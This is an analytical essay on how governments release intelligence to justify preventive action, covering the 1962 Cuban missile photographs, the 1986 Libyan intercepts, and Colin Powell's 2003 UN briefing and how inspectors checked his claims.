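# Releasing intelligence to justify preventive action: Powell at the UN in 2003, Syria's reactor in 2008, and evidence of illicit AI training

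## What it means to release intelligence, and how to judge a release

Intelligence is information that a government collects and analyses in secret to help it make decisions. Most of it stays secret, but governments sometimes publish some on purpose, usually to win support from other governments, their own legislature or the public for something they are about to do or have just done. This is called a release, unlike a leak, in which someone discloses secrets without permission.

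Releases matter most when a state uses them to justify force against a danger that has not yet fully developed. In one such release, on 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. His central claims proved false. In another, on 24 April 2008, American officials published photographs of a building at al-Kibar in Syria, which Israeli aircraft had destroyed the year before, and said it had been a nuclear reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed this in September 2026. Governments would again have to judge whether such claims were true if they agreed to limit the training of AI models and one of them accused another of a secret training run.

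### From raw material to assessment

An intercepted call, an informant's story or an aerial photograph means little until someone interprets it. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, described an example in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, written for the agency's own journal. According to Kent (1972), a U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba in six minutes on the morning of 14 October 1962 and took 928 pictures. Copies reached the photo-interpreters just before ten the next morning. By four in the afternoon they were almost certain the pictures showed large surface-to-surface missiles, and about an hour later they were sure enough to tell CIA headquarters. President Kennedy heard the following morning.

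The film was the evidence from which analysts drew their assessment, "These are Soviet missile sites." That assessment went far beyond what an untrained viewer could see, which on the best prints was some long cylinders, some things like oil trucks and a cleared field. The president's brother Robert studied the same images and found them baffling. The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* quotes him as admitting, "I, for one, had to take their word for it."

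American analysts now label an assessment with both a likelihood and a confidence level, which outsiders often confuse. Likelihood is how probable the analysts think something is, on a scale from remote to nearly certain. Confidence (low, medium or high) is how good their grounds are for that judgment. *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ties confidence to the logic and evidence behind a judgment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' grasp of the subject. An analyst can therefore think something is very likely but have low confidence in that judgment, for instance because it rests on a single informant whom nobody has managed to question.

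These rules came out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which the National Intelligence University counts among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded with a law in 2004, and from 2007 the directive required analysts to give their level of confidence and the basis for it. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director last re-approved the standards in June 2023. Careful labels don't guarantee that a judgment is right, and experienced analysts with excellent reputations can be wrong. Kent's own office failed to foresee the Cuban deployment only weeks before the U-2 photographed it.

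### What publication costs

Sources and methods are the people, devices and techniques a government uses to collect intelligence, and they work only as long as the target does not know about them. If a government publishes an intercepted message, the target learns that someone can read its code and changes the code. If it publishes what an informant heard in a meeting, the target can look for the informant among the people who were in the room. Releasing a picture from a satellite or aircraft usually does less damage, because most states assume that others watch them from above, and the target learns only what the image reveals about the camera. A photograph from inside a building is far more dangerous to release, because it can expose the person who took it.

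Governments have to choose between exposing a violation and protecting the source that revealed it, a choice that the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. The details a government removes to protect a source (the place, the date, the exact words, the name of the witness) are very often the ones an outsider would need to test the claim.

It therefore helps to judge separately whether evidence is persuasive and whether it is verifiable. Evidence is persuasive if it changes what an audience believes, whether or not it is true, and verifiable if someone independent of the accuser can test it. When French newspapers printed pictures of Cuba in October 1962, hardly anyone doubted the story, but the pictures were almost impossible to verify. An embassy employee had photographed four prints on the floor by window light, officials had cut off the place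 names and numbers, and the papers had reproduced the results as coarse half-tones. Kent thought that even the best photo-interpreter in France might have had trouble telling what they showed.

### Prevention, pre-emption and Article 51

Pre-emption is the use of force against an attack that is about to happen, as when an army strikes first at troops already massing on its border. Preventive action is the use of force against a danger that the attacker expects to grow, such as a weapons programme some years from completion. The two require different evidence because other states can see massing troops, whereas a government arguing for prevention has to show what a programme is for and where it will lead, which is mostly a matter of assessment. Prevention also leaves more time to check the evidence.

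Officials use the words loosely. Reagan told Congress that the American air strikes on Libya in April 1986 were "pre-emptive", but he described them as a response to an earlier bombing and a way to deter more, and he named no particular imminent attack.

International law gives little guidance on what evidence a state should release. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and a state that uses force on this ground must report it to the Security Council immediately. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the right covers pre-emption, and few extend it to prevention. The article sets no standard of proof and doesn't specify what the report must contain or who should examine it. The United States reported its strikes on Libya to the Council; the War Powers Resolution Reporting Project's *Report 19860416A* lists the letter as UN document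 S/17990. A state can meet the duty with such a letter and publish no evidence, so when it does publish evidence, its reasons are political.

### Stevenson's photographs, October 1962

By the time Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba on the evening of 22 October, allied leaders had already accepted his account, and the photographs had done little to persuade them. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, looked at the photographs for only a few seconds. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, at first said that he needed no evidence, because Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent envoy to misinform him.

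Journalists were harder to convince. On the morning after the speech, most of the British press doubted the claim, and André Fontaine of *Le Monde* pointed out that American intelligence sometimes made mistakes. Kent offered him a private briefing and began by admitting that neither of them had the expertise to identify the terrain as Cuban. Fontaine agreed to go on because Fidel Castro had just complained in a speech that American aircraft were violating Cuban airspace. The complaint independently confirmed part of the American account, against Castro's own interest. It also meant that the flights were no longer much of a secret.

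The public test came at the Security Council on 25 October. When the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, suggested that the Americans had no proof, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, had photographs displayed on an easel at the back of the room. The transcript, *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Stevenson, 1962), describes them. Three showed the same area north of the village of Candelaria. It was empty countryside in late August. One day the week before the meeting it had a few tents and new tracks, and twenty-four hours later it had tents for four or five hundred men, seven missile trailers and four machines for raising missiles to firing position. Two others showed open land near Guanajay in August and concrete launch pads and bunkers being built there about six weeks later. Further enlargements showed other sites.

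He was fairly careful not to overstate what the pictures showed. He told the Council that no warheads were visible yet and that one arched building "may well be intended" to store them.

The exhibits were testable because Stevenson gave details with them. Two days earlier, American officials had been removing locations from the prints they gave to the press, but Stevenson named the places and showed them on a map. He identified the smaller missiles as the type the Soviet Union displayed in its Moscow parades, so anyone could compare them with pictures of the parades. He invited delegates to study the prints in a nearby room after the meeting. When Zorin scoffed at their authenticity, Stevenson asked whether the Soviet Union would get Cuba to admit a UN team, and offered to direct the team to the sites.

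That offer would have been an enormous risk for a government that was bluffing, because inspectors could have checked the stated places for objects many metres long. Castro refused to admit inspectors, but the Soviet Union confirmed the claim within weeks by taking the missiles home. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) calls this a "prompt, very public, and verified withdrawal". Commentators later spoke of an "Adlai Stevenson moment" whenever a government seemed to produce incontrovertible evidence in public, and they measured Powell against it in 2003.

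### The Libyan messages, April 1986

On 5 April 1986 a bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed two of them and a Turkish woman. American aircraft bombed Libya nine days later, and Ronald Reagan explained why on television. He described three communications between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin (US Information Service, 1986). He said Tripoli had ordered the embassy on 25 March to attack Americans, the embassy had told Tripoli on 4 April that the attack would come the next morning, and it had reported success the following day. He called the evidence "direct", "precise" and "irrefutable".

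Reagan produced no recording, transcript or translation. Envoys told allied heads of government more, but only by word of mouth. The public had only his summary, but it gave the dates and direction of three messages, which Libya could see were known only to someone reading its traffic. A private warning in March had revealed less. The State Department had told East Germany that Libyans were planning an attack in West Berlin, and files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, record that the East Germans took this to mean the Americans had an agent among the planners, which was wrong.

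Former officials predicted the result within days of the address. In the press report *Publicity to Complicate U.S. Spying, Experts Says*, one of them expected Libya to change its codes and its methods of communicating. On 18 April, four days after the broadcast, Tripoli ordered the overseas posts of the organisation that had sent the Berlin messages to stop using cipher. William Odom, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later spoke of "just deadly losses" in coverage of Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Harmful News Leaks Cited*.

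It is less clear how much of this the president himself caused. Odom blamed news reports but declined to give details, and a magazine had hinted on 7 April, a week before the address, that the Americans were reading Libyan messages. The damage may also have spread well beyond Libya. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The News International, described how the CIA read other countries' secrets through rigged cipher machines made by the Swiss company Crypto AG. Miller concluded that Reagan's words appeared to have jeopardized that operation.

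The Reagan White House seems to have been willing to accept such losses. In NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, Johnson (1999) complains that it used intelligence to advance foreign policy "regardless of security implications". His best-known example is from 1983, when the administration played the intercepted cockpit conversation of the Soviet pilot who shot down a Korean airliner, and in this case the public could hear the evidence.

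A court later tested part of the Libyan claim. In 2001, fifteen years after the address, Berlin judges found that members of the Libyan secret service and staff of the Libyan embassy in East Berlin had planned the bombing, CBS News reported, but that prosecutors had not proved that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, ordered it. The presiding judge complained of the "limited willingness" of the American and German governments to share intelligence, so protecting the source still made the claim harder to check.

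### Four questions to put to a release

Neither law nor intelligence practice offers an agreed test for judging a public release. The four questions below are a provisional test, and the cases of 1962 and 1986 help explain them.

1. What did the accuser show, and what did it only assert? A summary of a secret document counts as assertion, however exact it sounds. The Libyan message of 4 April told its readers to watch for results the next morning, and was too vague for anyone to act on. In Reagan's address it became notice that "the attack would be carried out".

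2. Who could check it without the accuser's help? Delegates who studied Stevenson's prints with one of his aides beside them were still relying on the Americans. A UN team standing in a field near Candelaria would not have been. Independent checkers can include inspectors, rival governments with their own satellites, journalists, courts and sometimes the accused.

3. Which innocent explanations did it exclude? Evidence that merely fits the accusation is weak if it fits something harmless equally well. A long cylinder might be a fuel tank. Seven of them on trailers, next to four erectors, in a camp that was not there the day before, are much harder to explain away. Even a genuine message can leave an important alternative standing, as the Berlin judges found when they asked who had given the order.

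4. How sure did the accuser claim to be, and was that its analysts' real view? In 1962 Kennedy asked the head of the photo-interpretation centre whether he was sure, and was told that he was as sure as a photo-interpreter can be of anything. The public claim matched the private one. In 1986 the match was poorer. West Germany challenged the word "irrefutable" immediately, and Hersh, in *Target Qaddafi*, reported that some NSA experts had come to similar doubts, which concerned the way the messages had been handled and translated. Outsiders can rarely answer this question when it matters most, because they learn what the analysts thought only from a leak, an inquiry or a declassified file.

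## Powell's briefing to the Security Council, 5 February 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had given up its banned weapons and threatened "serious consequences" if it did not. Inspectors returned to Iraq later that month after four years away. UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. By February the inspectors had found a few empty chemical warheads but no stock of weapons. The United States and Britain thought inspections could not disarm Iraq, and they were preparing to use force. France, Russia, China and Germany wanted the inspections to continue.

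Powell mainly wanted to persuade these doubters that the inspectors would never succeed, no matter how much time they had, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powell calls Iraqi breach 'undeniable'*. He spoke for 75 minutes, by RFE/RL's count. He played three recordings and showed the 45 slides that accompany the transcript in the White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). He told the ministers he was giving them "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence".

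### The recordings

All three recordings were of Iraqi officers talking to each other in Arabic. The first was made on 26 November 2002, the day before inspections resumed. A colonel in the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, told a general that he had a modified vehicle from a company called al-Kindi. The general said he was worried that the unit had something left, and the colonel replied that they had "evacuated everything". Powell told the Council that al-Kindi was well known for its work on banned weapons.

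The ministers could hear two men on the tape who were anxious about inspectors, but they had to trust the Americans about who the men were, when they spoke, and what they said before and after the extract. Arabic speakers, including the delegation from Syria, which had a seat on the Council that year, could check the translation, but nobody could tell from the tape what the vehicle was.

The Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's intelligence branch, commented on two drafts of Powell's speech, and its memos appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). INR thought the intercepted conversation was close to conclusive evidence that the Iraqi officers were hiding a prohibited vehicle. But its analysts became uneasy when the drafters removed some identifying details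 to protect sources and methods. The shortened text suggested long-range missiles, while the full evidence available to INR pointed more towards anti-aircraft missiles, so the cuts made the claim look more serious than it was.

The third recording, a few weeks old, was of two commanders on the radio. One told the other to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up in the wireless instructions. Powell explained the order as if he were the officer, telling his men to stop mentioning the agents because someone was listening. The White House transcript puts this explanation in quotation marks, just like the officers' words, but the officers don't give that reason in anything Powell quoted from the tape. The order could also have come from an army that feared outsiders would misread old instructions, including instructions for defending itself against gas.

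### What the second recording said

Iraq had promised on 20 January to search for more chemical warheads after the inspectors found twelve empty ones. Powell said the second recording was made on 30 January, when an officer at Republican Guard headquarters called an officer in the field about forbidden ammunition that might be found. In Powell's English version, the headquarters officer said they had sent a message the day before "to clean out all of the areas, the scrap areas, the abandoned areas", and then added, "Make sure there is nothing there." Powell called this part of a system of hiding things from the inspectors.

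The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) quotes the State Department's own translation as "we sent you a message to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas." It contains no order to clean anything out or to make sure that nothing was there. The change matters because Iraq had just promised to search its depots, and an order to inspect the scrap areas may have been part of keeping that promise. Adding an order to clean them out makes the officer sound as if he is destroying evidence.

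Critics accuse Powell of adding the incriminating words himself. Bob Woodward wrote in *Plan of Attack* that Powell decided to add his own interpretation of the intercepts to the rehearsed script, "taking them substantially further". The Intercept calls the result fabricated evidence and reports that the State Department's translation disappeared from its website after a journalist, Gilbert Cranberg, asked about it, although a copy survives in a web archive. Imad Khadduri, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, confirmed for The Intercept that the archived translation was right. The CIA's post-war investigation found that five days before the call an Iraqi official had told Republican Guard leaders to certify that their units held no banned weapons, which supports the innocent reading of the call.

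The evidence that the words changed is strong, but it is less clear that the whole conversation was harmless. Later on the tape, according to Powell, the caller from headquarters told the officer to destroy the message after carrying it out, so that no one would see it. The Intercept doesn't dispute that line, and an army that was openly helping inspectors would have had little reason to give such an order. An accurate translation would have left the Council with a suspicious but ambiguous exchange.

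Powell's wording soon became the official version. The State Department's transcript, *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (Powell, 2003), extends the quotation to include "Remember the first message: evacuate it", which was clearly Powell's own comment to the ministers. The American military's news service repeated the stronger version in *Powell at U.N* (DVIDS), citing a translation by government officials. The recording was one of the easiest exhibits to check, since the Americans had played the Arabic aloud.

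### The satellite images

Powell admitted that the satellite images were hard for the average person, and for him, to interpret. His main example was an ammunition depot at Taji, where he said four of the fifteen bunkers pictured held chemical weapons. As evidence, he pointed to a small building, which he said contained special guards and leak-detection equipment, and a truck, which he said was for decontamination. In a second image, from 22 December, both were gone from two of the bunkers and UN vehicles were arriving. Powell concluded that the Iraqis had cleaned up, and he suspected that they had known the inspectors were coming.

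The ministers could see that a truck in one picture was missing from the other, but they had to take the Americans' word that it was for decontamination and that such trucks were a sign of chemical weapons. Powell didn't say when the satellite had taken the first picture, so his listeners couldn't tell whether the truck had left the day before or weeks earlier. INR had pointed out that decontamination vehicles are water trucks, which have legitimate uses. Iraq had also told UNMOVIC that it had held an exercise with conventional explosives at one suspected site. A fire-safety truck would normally be present at such an exercise, and the analysts thought Iraq's explanation might be plausible.

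Powell's claims about Taji were easier to check than most of the briefing, because he had named the place and one date. A minister could have asked Blix what his team had found there, and France and Russia had their own satellites.

Powell said analysts had seen "housecleaning" at close to 30 sites shortly before the inspectors arrived, though he conceded that he didn't know precisely what Iraq was moving. One of his three examples was a line of trucks on 25 November at the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute, where he said the Americans almost never saw one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later learned that an analyst at the agency that interpreted satellite pictures had reviewed earlier images and thought the traffic was routine. He raised this informally with his supervisors, but colleagues disagreed and the agency had no procedure for an independent review. He was surprised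 to hear the claim in the speech.

Powell also showed a May 2002 picture of cargo vehicles and a decontamination vehicle at al-Musayyib, and said a human source had confirmed that chemical weapons moved through the site "at that time". The committee found only one human source report, which described a possible movement between August and November, months after the picture. A second picture, from July, showed that the Iraqis had bulldozed the ground, and Powell said they had done it to remove traces of chemicals. The underlying report had called bulldozing a common fire precaution at ammunition depots, though one that could also hide evidence. The other delegations could not have known about these differences, because only the Americans had the source's report and the analysts' notes.

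### The drawings of mobile laboratories

Powell said Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He had no photographs of them, but he showed American drawings, based on informants' descriptions, of trucks and railway cars fitted with tanks, pumps and fermenters. The main informant was an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one of these plants and had been there in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. He also said production began at midnight on Thursdays because Iraq didn't expect inspections on the Muslim holy day. Powell cited three supporting sources: a civil engineer, an unnamed person "in a position to know" and an Iraqi major who had defected. Powell said Iraq had at least seven of these factories, on perhaps 18 trucks.

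The drawings made the claim more persuasive but no easier to verify, because they looked like plans of real machines but contained only what the informants had said. Powell described the sources only by their work, saying that Iraq would kill the engineer if it found him. He then used the difficulty of checking as an argument against inspections, asking how anyone could find 18 trucks among the thousands on Iraq's roads. By that reasoning, the inspectors' failure to find anything would not count against the claim.

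One government on the Council, Germany, could have looked further into the engineer's account. Powell said the engineer was hiding in another country. He was in Germany, and German intelligence had questioned him. The German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, was chairing the meeting because Germany held the Council's presidency that month.

### The aluminium tubes

Powell told the Council that American experts disagreed about the purpose of the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy from eleven countries. Most, he said, thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for use in a bomb. "Other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" thought they were casings for artillery rockets. He didn't mention that INR, the State Department's own intelligence bureau, agreed with the other experts.

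Powell then argued, as what he called an old soldier, that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. He said their specifications were stricter than the United States required for similar rockets and had become stricter from one batch to the next, with the latest batch having a protective coating on very smooth surfaces. He asked why anyone would take so much trouble over tubes that, if used in rockets, would soon blow up.

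This was the most testable technical claim in the briefing, and INR had told Powell's staff two days earlier that it was wrong. Its analysts wrote that the closest American equivalent was the Mark 66 rocket, which used the same aluminium alloy and had similar tolerances (permitted deviations from the specified size). The CIA preferred to compare the tubes with a different rocket that had looser tolerances. INR objected that this rocket wasn't made of high-strength aluminium and that Iraq had copied its own rocket from an Italian model fired from aircraft. INR did accept that Powell could fairly call the Iraqi tolerances suspiciously tight.

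The Mark 66 specifications weren't secret, and the State Department planned to share them with the IAEA, so a foreign defence ministry could have checked the comparison. A minister could also have consulted ElBaradei, who had reported nine days earlier that the tubes seemed to suit the rockets Iraq described.

### The alleged link to al-Qaeda

The last part of the case tied Iraq to al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. It centred on Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian-born militant. Powell said Zarqawi had spent two months in Baghdad in 2002 for medical treatment and that his followers ran a poisons camp in north-eastern Iraq. Powell showed a picture of the camp and a chart of arrests in Europe. He then said an al-Qaeda prisoner had told interrogators that Iraq had offered two of the group's associates training in chemical or biological weapons.

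The picture showed the place but not who controlled it, and Powell acknowledged that it was in a Kurdish area outside Saddam Hussein's control. He gave no supporting evidence for the prisoner's story. French, British, Spanish and Italian ministers could ask their own police about the arrests. But even if every arrest was sound, the arrests would show only that militants linked to Zarqawi were active in Europe, not whether Baghdad was helping them.

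The Germans again had evidence of their own, from Shadi Abdalla, a member of Zarqawi's group whom they had arrested in 2002. He told investigators that the group saw itself as competing with al-Qaeda. The CNN analyst Peter Bergen considers Powell's case very thin even on the intelligence available then. In 2016 Powell told Frontline that Zarqawi had been "almost a passing reference", although Zarqawi's name appears about twenty times in the transcript of the briefing.

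### How the text was written and vetted

The speech began in December 2002 as a reply to Iraq's 12,200-page declaration that it had no banned weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff, asked the CIA to draft it before anyone had decided who would deliver it. When the CIA presented a version on 28 December, the NSC wanted more detail, so a senior intelligence officer added material and rewrote it as a speech. On 24 January the NSC, which already knew what it wanted to argue, thought the nuclear case was weak and asked the CIA for more support.

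The CIA learned on 28 January that Powell would give the speech. He then spent several days at its headquarters working through the text with analysts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, participants remembered heated arguments about what to include. Vice President Dick Cheney's office had sent the speechwriters more than 40 pages setting out the case it wanted Powell to make.

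A State Department official who worked on the speech told the committee that nothing from a single source went into it, but a CIA analyst and another official who also worked on it said they hadn't heard of any such rule. The speech did include a single-source claim. Powell said that "sources" had described a missile brigade hiding biological warheads in palm groves, but the agencies could give the committee only one report to support this.

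The vetting did remove some bad claims. In one draft, Powell was to say that the aluminium tubes were so delicate that he could deform one by rolling it under his hand on a table. Engineers at the Department of Energy told the committee this was untrue, and the final speech omitted it.

But the speech included a new claim about magnets. Powell said that Iraq wanted to make magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges. No earlier intelligence report had made this comparison. The weights did match, but the old magnets of that weight were made of a different material, and the department knew of no centrifuge that used such light magnets of the kind Iraq wanted.

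The most serious failure concerned the mobile laboratories. Only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA, had met the chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. The official read the draft and, the day before the speech, e-mailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. He questioned whether Curveball was who he claimed to be and pointed out that the Iraqi major was a known fabricator. The deputy chief replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", but invited him to discuss his doubts.

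The two men met that evening. According to the employee, the deputy chief told him it was too late to raise these concerns. The deputy chief couldn't remember saying so. He said he had heard the objections many times and assumed the analysts had dealt with them.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a formal warning about the major's information in May 2002. A defence official who knew about the warning attended two of the drafting meetings. But the text didn't identify the major and nobody discussed him, so the official didn't realise that the major was one of the sources and couldn't check the claim against the warning.

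### What INR objected to

INR sent its first memo on 31 January according to the Senate committee, or 29 January according to The Intercept. The analysts rated passages from one star, for a claim that was plausible but not strong, to five stars, for a smoking gun. They marked the passages they trusted least "WEAK". They said they were judging "analytic merit, not persuasive power".

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted 38 claims in the memo that INR called weak or unsubstantiated. The drafters removed or changed 28 of them. The cuts included a suggestion that terrorists might come through Baghdad to pick up biological weapons, and a photograph of an Iraqi with "marks on his arm" offered as evidence of human experiments. Powell still accused Iraq of experimenting on prisoners.

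On 3 February INR called the new draft "vastly improved" and listed the seven points it still found most problematic. By the committee's reckoning, the drafters removed or modified three. Four stayed in:

- the habit of presenting informants' reports as fact, with phrases such as "we know that";
- the story that Iraqi agents were driving secret files around the countryside in cars;
- the dispersal of missiles with biological warheads;
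- the claim that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements.

Powell also kept some of the claims that INR had marked as weak in the first memo. He told the Council that Iraqi intelligence agents had taken the place of weapons experts to deceive inspectors. INR had called such stories "not credible" because the inspectors conducting interviews were often leading scientists, whose questions on subjects such as nuclear physics and microbiology would soon have exposed an impostor.

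INR's analysts missed some errors. They raised no objection to the claim about mobile laboratories, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out, and thought there was an even chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox. The analysts gave five stars to passages about Iraq's past deception of inspectors, much of which was already public. They rated most of the new secret material lower, so the most reliable parts of the speech were generally those that did not require releasing intelligence.

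### How sure the Americans were

Powell told the Council that solid sources backed every statement he made, and that his examples of Iraqi deception were "facts, corroborated by many sources". INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, had written two days earlier that "multiple corroboration" hardly guaranteed that information on Iraq was authentic.

The agencies' agreed estimate of October 2002 was also less certain than the speech in places. It acknowledged having "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile before putting it at 100 to 500 tons. Powell gave the same range as "our conservative estimate". He also said that numerous intelligence reports indicated that Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, but the estimate had inferred that number from gaps in Iraq's accounts, with "no direct evidence". Later inquiries found that Iraq had neither the chemical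 stockpile nor the missiles.

Powell has always denied that he lied. HuffPost's *Colin Powell Gets Mad at Me* quotes his memoir, where he wrote that he had not known the information was false, but argues that he must have known much of it was. His chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, has accused members of the administration of outright lies but doesn't believe Powell knowingly told any, according to Truthout's *Powell's Chief of Staff*.

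The memos are strong evidence that Powell's department had warned him that particular claims were weak. The second intercept is harder to excuse because its wording changed. But a warning that a claim is weak doesn't prove it false, and the CIA, which had more analysts and more access to sources, approved all the intelligence in the final text. Powell can fairly be accused of claiming far more certainty than his own analysts had, whether or not he knew the truth.

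### Two audiences

The speech was a success in the United States. Ray McGovern, a former CIA analyst, writes in his hostile account *Colin Powell Conned or Con Man* that the Washington Post's editorial pages were full of praise the next day. Gallup found that 58 per cent of Americans favoured invading Iraq just before the speech and 63 per cent just after it, but support fell back to 59 per cent later that month. Powell probably moved some opinion, but a majority already favoured an invasion and most of the gain was brief.

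The Council's doubters did not change their position. Later in the meeting, the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors. Igor Ivanov of Russia said experts would have to study the American material, and he and Tang Jiaxuan of China urged governments with evidence to hand it to the inspectors. Fischer also wanted the inspectors to continue their work and examine the new information.

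These ministers may not have thought Powell was wrong about concealment. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that Powell had concentrated on Iraqi deception, while most governments were more interested in the threat and had heard no new evidence that it was urgent enough to justify an invasion. It quoted the Jordan Times, which wanted the inspectors to have the time and resources to answer the American charges.

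The disagreement over Powell's briefing was about preventive action as much as about facts. Powell told the Council that leaving Iraq with its weapons for "a few more months or years" was not an option, but he offered no evidence that an attack was imminent. *Now Powell Tells Us*, in The Nation, reports that he later said neither he nor his department's leading experts had ever believed Iraq was an imminent nuclear threat. So there was time to check his claims, and inspectors were already in Iraq to do it.

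American viewers had other reasons to accept the case. The September 2001 attacks had happened less than eighteen months earlier, and an alleged link to al-Qaeda made a distant weapons programme seem like a threat to their own cities. They also trusted Powell personally. HuffPost quotes the journalist Margaret Carlson as saying in 2003, "Whatever Colin does, I'll go with." Foreign ministers could ask their own intelligence services, Blix and ElBaradei about parts of the speech, but most television viewers had only Powell's word.

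## How Powell's claims were checked, 2003 to 2005

UN inspectors were already working in Iraq when Powell spoke on 5 February 2003, and they stayed at work until 17 March (IAEA, 2003), which gave them 40 days to check his claims. The invasion began two days later. By then the inspectors had rejected his main piece of nuclear evidence and offered a harmless explanation for his main satellite exhibit. His claims about mobile laboratories and about Iraq training al-Qaeda stood for another year.

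### Blix and the trucks at Taji

Hans Blix replied to Powell on 14 February. In his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003), he told the ministers that UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. Powell had suspected that the Iraqis knew inspectors were coming to Taji, but Blix said his teams had seen no convincing evidence of advance warning before any inspection.

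Blix then disclosed that the satellite had taken Powell's two pictures of the depot several weeks apart. That greatly weakened the exhibit, because a truck can leave an ammunition depot for many reasons over several weeks. Iraq had also declared the site, so it would have expected a visit. Blix said the movement of munitions could "just as easily have been a routine activity" as an attempt to hide banned weapons.

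He said the pictures fitted a harmless explanation as well as the American one, without claiming that the American one was wrong. He was drawing on inspections in which tips from intelligence agencies had led his teams to sites that held only conventional munitions. Those visits showed that Iraq moved ordinary arms around the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Challenge Washington Over Weapons Evidence* (2003) reported that the two inspectorates had carried out 577 inspections in eleven weeks without confirming the American claims.

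Some of Blix's findings counted against Iraq. He said that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, though he cautioned against concluding that they existed. He also reported that missile experts from several countries, using data Iraq had supplied, had unanimously found that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. This confirmed a charge Powell had made.

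The experts' verdict on another of Powell's missile exhibits, a stand for testing engines, was less clear. Powell had said that Iraq clearly intended it for missiles that could fly 1,200 kilometres. The experts agreed that the stand could take more powerful engines than those Iraq was using, but the inspectors had not connected it with any banned activity.

### Iraq's reply

On 19 February 2003 Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Aldouri, forwarded a reply in 34 numbered paragraphs from the foreign minister, Naji Sabri (*Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, 2003). Iraq knew better than anyone whether the charges were true, but few governments trusted its word.

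Sabri's most useful replies gave explanations that inspectors could test. He accepted that Powell's photograph of a missile site at al-Musayyib was genuine, but said it showed crews overhauling an old type of missile with a range of 70 kilometres, and that inspectors had watched the work. He said the engine stand was for small engines, which Iraq tested horizontally, and that this required a large exhaust vent. Powell thought the stand's new roof was meant to block satellites, but Sabri said it was there to keep out the weather. He also pointed out that the previous UN inspectorate, UNSCOM, had accounted for all but two of 819 Scud-type missiles in 1997, and had found remains of those two.

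He handled the recordings badly. He said any amateur could have faked them, and did not explain what the officers had been talking about. He could have pointed out that Iraq was publicly searching its depots for stray warheads at the time. He also blamed Iran for the 1988 gas attack that killed thousands of Kurds at Halabja. Iraq had carried out that attack, so readers had a good reason to doubt the rest of his letter.

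Sabri also altered his quotations from Blix. Blix had said that Iraq "almost always" gave inspectors prompt access, and Sabri dropped the "almost". He quoted Blix as saying that UNMOVIC had found no banned weapons, but left out the empty chemical munitions that Blix had mentioned in the same sentence.

Sabri's best argument did not depend on his honesty. Resolution 1441 asked governments to give the inspectors any information they had about banned programmes. He said that if the Americans knew a missile brigade was hiding biological warheads in palm groves, they should have told the inspectors, who could have gone to look.

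### ElBaradei on the tubes, the magnets and Niger

Powell had asked why Iraq kept tightening the specifications of its aluminium tubes if it wanted them only for rockets. Mohamed ElBaradei answered on 7 March, in a speech that the IAEA published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His inspectors had collected design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and had interviewed the Iraqis involved. The agency had also brought in people from several countries with experience of making centrifuges.

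They found that Iraqi engineers had first set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets they wanted to copy. The copies worked badly. The project languished for long periods and went through several committees, each of which changed the specifications. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

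The inspectors found that the magnets Iraq had already bought were used in missile guidance systems, industrial machines, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the twelve magnet designs Iraq declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing. ElBaradei left open whether a production line that Iraq had ordered in 2001 but not received could make centrifuge magnets, because Iraq's engineers probably knew how to make suitable ones.

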